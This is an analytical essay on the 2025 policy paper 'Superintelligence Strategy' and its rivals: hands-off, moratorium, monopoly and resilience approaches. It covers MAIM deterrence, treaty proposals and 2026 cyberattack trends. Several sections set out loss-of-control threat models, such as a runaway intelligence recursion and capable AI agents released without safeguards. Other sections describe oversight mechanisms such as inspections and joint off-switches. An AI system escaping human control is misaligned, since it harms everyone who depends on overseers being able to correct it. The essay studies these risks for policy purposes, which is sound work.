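# Superintelligence Strategy's case against hands-off, moratorium and monopoly approaches to AI

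## What did "Superintelligence Strategy" propose, and how did it sort its rivals?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on how states should handle AI that surpasses human abilities. It treats advanced AI as a national security problem on the scale of nuclear weapons. Its central idea is that great powers can deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

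Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang released the paper in March 2025, in a standard version for general readers and a longer expert version, which they revised in April. In the newsletter announcing it, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety introduced Hendrycks as its director, Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google and Wang as chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Wang left Scale AI in June 2025 to become Meta's first chief AI officer. He leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang* page, and Fortune (2025) linked the unit to Mark Zuckerberg's pursuit of superintelligence.

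Hendrycks explained the paper's timing on a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja. AI models that reason through problems were improving fast, and he wanted a strategy ready when politicians started asking for one. China had also drawn much closer to the United States in AI, which weakened the case for racing ahead.

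"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It rarely uses the more common term "artificial general intelligence", because AI abilities develop unevenly and there is no clear point at which AI becomes general. Hendrycks said on the podcast that a system might do most of the work on mathematics papers before any robot can fold his laundry. For policy, the paper focuses instead on tracking three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

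### The threats a strategy has to meet

Hendrycks and colleagues judge every strategy by how it copes with rival states, rogue actors and loss of control over AI itself.

Superintelligence Strategy presents rival states as a danger because AI could change what makes a state powerful. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country's economic weight comes to depend on how many AI chips it owns. A military breakthrough might give one state "subnuclear dominance", such as the ability to wreck an enemy's infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack, though the enemy would still have its nuclear deterrent. The more serious possibility is a strategic monopoly, in which one state completely dominates all others, including nuclear powers. That state would need a way to stop the others from striking back, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, or a missile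 defense that works. The paper treats superintelligence as a shortcut to all such inventions, including ones nobody has yet thought of.

Rogue actors are terrorists and outlaw regimes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise, but in 1995 it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway. AI could give a similar group the expertise it lacks. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that biology and critical infrastructure both favor the attacker, and so rejects some people's claim that wide access to AI would help defenders just as much. A cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and the software that runs power grids and waterworks can go unpatched for years.

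Loss of control could come gradually, as companies and armies hand decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, or suddenly, if somebody deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. The most important case for the rest of the argument is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. If one AI could do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, 10,000 copies of it would in theory do a million researcher-years of work every year. Superintelligence Strategy assumes a much smaller gain, a tenfold speedup overall, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. Safeguards would have to keep up with systems that change faster than people can inspect them, and nobody can rehearse the later stages safely. The paper calls losing control "highly likely and the default" if people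 start such a process at full speed.

The recursion also makes the other dangers worse, because the state that controls one might win a strategic monopoly. Officials who fear losing that race might accept a double-digit chance of catastrophe. For comparison, "Superintelligence Strategy" notes that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

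### Three strategies rejected, and a fourth proposed

Against this background the authors take up three existing proposals and dismiss each in a paragraph.

The hands-off strategy, which Superintelligence Strategy also calls "YOLO", places no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies could sell chips to adversaries and keep releasing advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strategy invites malicious use, because terrorists and rogue states would get the same systems as everyone else.

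The moratorium strategy would halt AI development, either immediately or once tests detect dangerous capabilities. "Superintelligence Strategy" discusses a voluntary halt rather than an enforced one, and predicts that the resulting treaties would be ineffective because armies want those capabilities. Without verification (ways for one state to check that another is keeping to limits on AI), each side would also suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

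The monopoly strategy concentrates advanced AI in one project, typically the US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission suggested in 2024. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this a destabilizing bid for dominance because satellites would spot the site, and China would move against it rather than wait for the US to dictate terms or cause an accident.

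"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a Multipolar Strategy with three parts. *Deterrence* uses the threat of sabotage to address the two largest dangers, superweapons and a runaway recursion. *Nonproliferation* means keeping AI chips and weaponizable AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would license and track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies would guard their model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), and developers would build in safeguards against misuse and test them. *Competitiveness* means keeping a state strong in the meantime. Its most urgent task is making AI chips at home, since the West depends on Taiwan for them and China might invade. It also includes drone supply chains, easier immigration for AI scientists and legal duties for AI agents.

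"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends security that would stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders but not a superpower, and it accepts that China could probably still spy on American laboratories. It says that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that expelling them would hurt the United States more than it helped. Perfect secrecy would also undermine deterrence by sabotage, which requires each side to see what the other is doing.

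### How the threat of sabotage would work

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The paper argues that a government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has reason to stop the project, whether it expects the rival to keep control of the AI or lose it. If the rival kept control, it could develop weapons that cancel everyone else's nuclear deterrent, and the government's survival would depend on the rival's choices. If the rival lost control, an AI that nobody could contain would endanger the watching country as much as the one that built it.

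*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in Time the week of the paper's release, argues that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters if Beijing were on the brink of a self-improving superintelligence. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals can carry it out, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they can. No one can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it. A government that expects rivals to disable its project before completion has little to gain from racing for dominance. Superintelligence Strategy argues that this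 deterrence can work without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as states all recognize the situation they are in. Deterrence still depends on rivals noticing the project in time and being willing to act.

They arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder:

1. espionage against a rival's AI projects
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that serve them
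4. kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes, on the same targets
5. broader hostilities, including threats to assets unconnected with AI

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical strikes are probably unnecessary. It recommends that states build up their less escalatory options so that none feels forced to escalate.

Much of the proposal concerns keeping this standoff stable, since a misreading could upset it. Each power should make its escalation ladder clear in advance, so that the other side does not mistake a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. States should also put large datacenters in remote places, as they do with missile silos. Hendrycks explained on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that the easiest way to stop a datacenter may be to disable its power plant, and it is better if that plant does not also supply a city.

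Inspections would help states tell a bid for superintelligence from a datacenter that runs consumer services. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Superintelligence Strategy also suggests that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility complies, which would protect commercial and military secrets in a way that human inspectors could not, though it acknowledges that this idea is speculative. States would also agree not to fortify their datacenters, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses. The paper also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states disable a project together.

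"Superintelligence Strategy" is inconsistent about whether MAIM exists yet. The abstract says MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, while the FAQ says the dynamic "may soon exist". On the podcast, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar. In the same FAQ, the authors flatly deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to Cold War analysts who studied MAD without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison is partly fair, but they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, and the op-ed in Time urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project will provoke retaliation. This is advice to threaten sabotage, and a threat only deters if the other side believes it would be carried out.

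### The middle column

Late in its expert version, "Superintelligence Strategy" compares its views with the alternatives in a table with three levels of control. It recommends the medium option in every row.

| Question | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to manage risk | Accelerate, with no restrictions | MAIM, nonproliferation and competitiveness | Pause AI |
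| Which states hold weaponizable AI | All, including rogue states | Several responsible states | One, with a strategic monopoly |
| Government's role at home | None | Light legislation, such as mandatory testing | Nationalization |
| Information security | Ordinary corporate security | Enough to stop well-funded terrorists | Enough to stop the most capable states |
| Autonomy for AIs | Liberate them | No rights for the foreseeable future | No rights ever |
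| Limits on AI behavior | Existing law only | The spirit of the law | Refusal of anything that might harm or offend |
| Historical model | Biological Weapons Convention | The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates | Baruch Plan |

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

The hands-off strategy is at one end of this table, and the moratorium and the Manhattan Project are at the other, in different rows. Supporters of a pause want nobody to build superintelligence for now, while supporters of a Manhattan Project want their own country to build it as fast as possible. The two strategies are alike only in that each would require a great deal of control over somebody.

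The layout also makes the paper's position look moderate, which depends on what the rows measure. If they measured how much force states threaten against one another, MAIM would not be in the middle, because neither the accelerators nor the supporters of a voluntary pause, as the paper describes them, plan to disable a foreign datacenter.

### Where the strategy is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff should be temporary, not last for decades, and that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI will have an incentive to accept inspection to lower the risk of sabotage. Meanwhile, AI spreads through the economy, countries grow richer, and leaders with more to lose become readier for détente. A slow intelligence recursion could then go ahead under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits, and eventually produce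 a superintelligence.

"Superintelligence Strategy" objects to a hurried, unilateral recursion, not to superintelligence as such. Its conclusion describes the supervised version in one sentence, but does not say who would supervise it or how states would agree that the risk had fallen far enough. Elsewhere, the paper says that meaningful human review holds the process to something like human speed, and that a project under competitive pressure will be tempted to drop that review.

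### Other ways to divide the field

The division into hands-off, moratorium and monopoly is the authors' own, and other strategists have drawn the map differently. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a publication of the research organization RAND, offer six archetypal strategies. A ChatGPT-written summary, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists them as follows:

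- preserving responsible US leadership in AI technology
- speeding up the use of AI across the domestic economy
- making the United States the hub of the world's AI networks
- ensuring safety and alignment at home
- maximizing the benefits for Americans
- maximizing the benefits for the world

These six archetypes differ in what a country should want from AI, while the three rejected strategies differ mainly in how much to restrain it. According to the same summary, the six are compatible and none is enough alone, so a government could combine several. The list includes neither a halt nor a strategic monopoly, though technological leadership leans toward monopoly.

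*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND proposal, fits none of the three categories. It proposes that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would do this by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces.

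## Does the paper describe the hands-off camp fairly, and is it right to reject it?

"Superintelligence Strategy" combines four claims in its description of the hands-off strategy. The first is that governments should require nothing of AI developers, not even tests of whether a model could help make weapons. The second is that governments should not control exports of AI chips. The third is that American companies should keep releasing the weights of advanced models. The fourth is that none of this is dangerous, because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues name nobody who believes all four, and it is hard to find anyone who does.

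### Who holds which claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closest to the hands-off position that the paper describes. In a 2023 essay, which Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarizes, he argues that AI is mathematics and code, and that nobody could contain it like plutonium without totalitarian methods. He also argues that existing law already covers most harmful uses, that open-source AI should be free of restrictions, and that governments should use AI for cybersecurity and biological defense. These views match roughly three of the paper's four claims about the hands-off camp, though using AI for defense is a weaker idea than expecting defenders to win. The claim about chips is missing, and because Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China comes to dominate AI, he has reason to oppose selling Chinese companies the best hardware.

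His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The firm told the sponsor that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this same argument to the hands-off camp, but the firm was objecting to one bill "as currently drafted", not to every possible requirement.

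Chip controls mostly have different opponents. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, would abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and wants open models to remain available. He also wants AI companies to police who uses their models and how, so he isn't against all restraint. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, called the controls on China a failure in May 2025. The think tank ITIF (2025) made a narrower complaint, that a Biden administration rule limiting chip exports to much of the world might drive some countries toward China by forcing them to choose between China and the United States.

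Open release has the widest support. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and a16z were among the first signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that OpenAI and Google later joined, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models but accepts protections against demonstrated harms. Some signatories have money at stake. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a16z describes itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a ban on open weights but wants chip controls and mandatory safety testing.

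People who want fast progress don't have to support open weights either. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage investment in better ones. Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the "effective accelerationism" movement, worries more about who controls AI. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he wants artificial general intelligence to come quickly, without any single company or government controlling it.

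No prominent accelerationist appears to have replied to the paper directly. On the day it was released, an anonymous Hacker News commenter attacked Hendrycks for his part in SB 1047 and said his side would leave the United States without a competitive strategy. Another user replied by asking for a substantive argument. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety newsletter made a more considered objection, that models are too useful and too easy to copy for nonproliferation to be the main approach. But this commenter accepts deterrence by sabotage and even wants to extend it to protect displaced workers.

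The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the pure hands-off position "remarkably popular" among people who are loud on Twitter, and he agrees with the paper in rejecting it. So the camp exists, at least as a sentiment. But influential people and companies hold only parts of that position, often with qualifications, and an argument against the whole position does not refute each part.

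### The paper's argument about attackers and defenders

The fourth claim matters most, because if AI favored defenders there would be little reason to restrict it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a technology with both peaceful and military uses can spread freely if it favors defense, but that states should restrict it if it favors attack, as they do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

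Superintelligence Strategy argues that attackers have the advantage in biology. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, while defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a treatment, manufacture it and get it to everyone at risk.

Superintelligence Strategy gives several reasons why critical infrastructure is patched slowly. A power company may be unable to shut down a system to update it. The software's developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. An AI that finds flaws quickly therefore helps whoever can act on them first.

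### What advocates of openness can answer

One reply is that controls concentrate power. Nvidia's letter warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. Stout expects a ban on open models to protect a handful of American companies from competition. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly say that they want several states, not a world government, to hold advanced AI. But that does little for people in those states who would depend on two or three companies for access to it.

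The chip controls are less sinister than their critics suggest. Mowshowitz points out that governments already enforce similar rules in many industries. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay by someone who advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that some export controls and customer checks are justifiable, but that the risks grow as the controls become more severe.

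Advocates also argue that defenders need open models. Stout notes that a subscription costing $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices, whereas free models running locally could detect phishing, review logs and sort security alerts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source for a similar reason. This is a good argument for keeping many models open, but it gives little support for releasing every model, because phishing detection does not need the most capable one in the world.

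Andreessen's plutonium comparison raises the harder question of whether any limit will last. Anyone can easily copy weights. Stout cites a study of American export rules for China from 2007, in which the controls cut targeted imports at first but also pushed the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents. He adds that Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from American models. Export rules can even encourage developers to publish weights. The Biden rule controlled exports of models trained on American-controlled hardware unless their developers published the weights, an exemption that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called an "escape hatch".

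Chips are easier to control than weights. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across scattered computers was only about 0.1% as large as a frontier model's. Training one frontier model that way might take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

A temporary limit can also be worth having. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured how long openly available models take to match the best closed ones at hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months gives the makers of closed models time to warn everyone else and prepare. An American ban on open models would not lengthen this lead much, though, because Chinese companies release strong open models too. Stout describes Kimi K3, which the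 Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as close to the best public models from early that year. Keeping such weights from terrorists would require China's cooperation.

### What the cyberattacks of 2026 show

Hacking provides the most evidence for testing the two sides' predictions. In late September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness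 among those the attackers used, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Both sides can find support in that warning. Open models helped attackers, but so did closed ones, and the attacks worked mainly on organizations that had neglected basic security. This neglect is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by slow patching.

Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which means the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from about 700 the year before to about 1,400.

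Other counts have risen less. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Cisco's Talos unit found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study newly published patches and work out how to attack systems that have not installed them. If so, each new patch puts organizations that are slow to install it at greater risk.

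Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gives a reason for the attackers' advantage that the paper does not rely on. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending AI lacks that signal and works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve its actions, which slows it down.

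Chismon was describing the present, and his agency expects the situation to improve. It says in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency adds that this requires investment and is not guaranteed. So the paper is right that AI does not favor defenders merely because everyone has it. Whether AI favors attackers permanently depends on how quickly organizations repair the flaws it finds.

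Defenders may have little time to prepare. On December 1, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the country's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, anyone could download a comparable one by the summer of 2027.

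### Biology is a different case

We can't infer much about pathogens from this evidence. A software company can send one patch to millions of computers overnight and use AI to look for the next flaw before an attacker finds it. Andreessen's proposal to use AI for biological defense might speed up vaccine design, but a vaccine can't reach people that quickly, because someone still has to test it, make it and give the injections.

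Advocates of open weights have been oddly quiet about biological weapons. Nvidia's letter and Stout both justify wide access with examples from cybersecurity, and neither discusses biological weapons. The letter also concedes that developers can neither control weights after release nor easily trace modified versions. If a company discovers a dangerous biological ability in a model after releasing its weights, it therefore cannot take the model back.

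It is uncertain how much AI would help a terrorist make a biological weapon. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, found that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialties. But a terrorist would still need materials, equipment and some manual skill to grow a virus. Mowshowitz says that nobody knows how much damage future models could enable, and concludes that governments should prepare to limit their spread in case they have to.

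That seems right, and is enough to defeat the claim that governments should not even require tests for weapons capabilities. Testing is a small burden compared with an engineered epidemic, and the damage from a mistaken release might be permanent. The argument does not justify closing all open models, since developers could still release those that pass.

### Accepting that AI will spread, and preparing for it

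The paper's categories leave out people who doubt that limits on AI will hold but still see a role for government. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and makes society fragile, because safety then depends on a few models staying guarded. They prefer resilience, meaning defenses that work no matter who has the AI. For example, email filters stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message, and companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders.

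Their case rests partly on expecting AI to change the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think institutions will set the pace of change, but they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They call resilience the most neglected defense.

RAND researchers give similar advice, but their reasoning starts from great-power rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller think belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race, and they want the United States to keep its options open in whatever world advanced AI produces. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He expects accidents to recur, as they do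 in other complex technologies, so he thinks a country that recovers well could overtake the one that first built the best models.

This view would be a better one for the paper to argue against than "YOLO". It assumes only that spending on defense works better than trying to keep AI scarce, not that AI inherently favors defenders. Britain has already set aside £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive agents, according to the NCSC's annual review.

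Resilience is again hardest to achieve against biological threats. DNA screening helps only if nearly every supplier does it, and stockpiles and disease monitoring take years to build. Delaying the spread of dangerous models by a few months would be valuable during those years, so resilience and nonproliferation complement each other more than their advocates sometimes suggest.

### How hands-off is the United States?

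The Trump administration's AI policy has been mixed from the start, though the administration might seem a natural supporter of the hands-off strategy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to cut regulation and encouraged open-weight models. It also called for government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, stricter enforcement of chip export controls and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Parts of the plan closely resemble what Superintelligence Strategy recommends.

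US chip policy has moved closer to the hands-off label. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports. Anthropic had urged it to keep the rule, warning that delaying it would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Around the same time, the government barred Nvidia from selling China its H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed that decision within months. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

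Policy on models, by contrast, has tightened. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Washington has restrained American developers more firmly than the "light legislation" in *Superintelligence Strategy* would, while allowing China to buy the chips that, according to the paper, most need to be controlled.

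## Is a moratorium unworkable, and how far does the paper's own plan differ from one?

Hendrycks and colleagues say moratorium supporters expect every major power to halt development once tests show that a model can, for example, hack or operate autonomously. But armed forces want AI with these capabilities, so they may respond to the same test results by speeding up. A treaty without verification would not ease rivals' suspicions, and a government that broke it would have little to fear. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write, and some states will start an intelligence recursion.

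This is a good argument against a voluntary halt, the only kind it addresses. Its points about verification and force don't apply to an agreement that has both. Its point about armies applies to any halt but is less decisive. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, even though many armies would have liked a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea acquired them after withdrawing. A treaty on superintelligence would have to do better, since a single violation could be catastrophic.

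### What supporters of a halt propose

In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an enforced international moratorium on frontier AI. Its members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft treaty language, including monitoring of advanced hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore have responded to proposals for an enforced moratorium in 2025, but they discussed only a voluntary one.

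The most detailed proposal for a moratorium came eight months after *Superintelligence Strategy*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of MIRI's technical governance team published a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They agree with the earlier paper that voluntary pauses fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

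The proposed treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The 10^24 limit is about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

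These limits would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^24 operations to reach now would take about 10^22 in four years, close to the threshold below which nobody would be monitoring. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, and officials would interview researchers to check that they had stopped. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

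Each country would use its own intelligence agencies to look for violations, and whistleblowers would get asylum. Members could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, though a refusal would look suspicious.

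*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets members use force as a last resort, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. They may sabotage a forbidden project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured attacks of this kind. A country that leaves the treaty must give up its large chip clusters, and others may still attack it if it works toward superintelligence. The commentary calls this deterrence regime "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

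So the treaty has the threat of force that Hendrycks and colleagues found missing. Its biggest problem is getting governments to sign. Scher and colleagues admit the political will does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### How far MAIM differs from an enforced halt

Some readers have complained that Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM, a regime of espionage and sabotage, the "default" while dismissing a diplomatic halt as "more an aspiration than a viable plan". The complaint is partly unfair, because "default" is a prediction about what frightened states will do without an agreement. But the paper applies a double standard. It faults the moratorium for lacking verification, and a few pages later it recommends inspections, AI verifiers and joint off-switches to make MAIM more stable. A treaty could use the same measures if they would work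 for MAIM.

A simple calculation illustrates how close a moratorium is to the paper's own plan. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its rivals catch it, which they do with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the state does better by complying when p exceeds G/(G + L).

Suppose the gain from undetected cheating, G, is 10. If the loss from being caught, L, is 5, rivals must catch more than two-thirds of cheating to deter it. If L is 30, anything above 25% is enough. In a voluntary halt L is 0, so the threshold is 100% and no amount of monitoring can make cheating an expected loss.

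Verification raises p and penalties raise L. The calculation is the same whether treaty inspectors or spies discover the cheating, and whether the penalty is a sanction or a cyberattack. An enforced treaty and MAIM therefore deter in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues even say that MAIM may produce "a stalemate that postpones the emergence of superintelligence", which is what supporters of a halt want.

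Both plans may also fail to deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance. Such a government might put G at 1,000, and then even a penalty of 30 would deter it only if rivals caught more than 97% of cheating. Scher and colleagues answer that the prize is illusory, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Their plan depends heavily on persuading leaders of this, since a leader who believed it would have little reason to cheat.

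The plans differ mainly in how much AI development they allow. MAIM allows ordinary development until a rival sees a bid for dominance, and it is meant to give way eventually to supervised recursion. The MIRI treaty would stop development much earlier, perhaps for decades, until researchers had a long record of success at alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend.

MAIM is also easier to start because no state has to sign anything. The advantage of a treaty is that its members agree beforehand on what would justify an attack. It's hard to believe, though, that a government whose datacenter had just been bombed would keep its promise not to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which finds both deterrence and cooperation more promising than a race, warns that deterrence risks military escalation. The treaty carries that risk too.

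### Is the red line too late?

David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, had already criticized MAIM in April 2025. Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), draws on existing research to list seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They have a credible ability to carry out the threat.
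5. They have a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the state might gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is the red line. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at an intelligence recursion, which he expected to take months and to be visible to rivals. Abecassis answers that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to respond, and that even if it doesn't, waiting for it leaves little margin for error. An AI that can write ordinary software unaided can probably help design its successor, so a company could move quickly from acceptable work to a recursion. The company could also automate its research gradually, without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

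Foreign governments would have to judge all this from a distance. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model much more capable after its main training ends.

Inspections would make the job easier, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to admit inspectors, yet without inspectors, rivals may not know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could threaten unrelated assets instead, but states have reason to resist such blackmail. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In the illustration above, if a state that gets caught still keeps half of its gain of 10, a penalty of 5 no longer makes cheating a losing bet.

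Abecassis concludes that states should draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. His fix would in effect turn MAIM into an enforced moratorium. Deterrence would prevent advanced AI development altogether, so the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to this and other criticisms in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. Scher and colleagues later gave almost the same range, "months or a few years". The two sides disagree more about how long a foreign government would take to be sure what it was seeing than about how fast a recursion would be.

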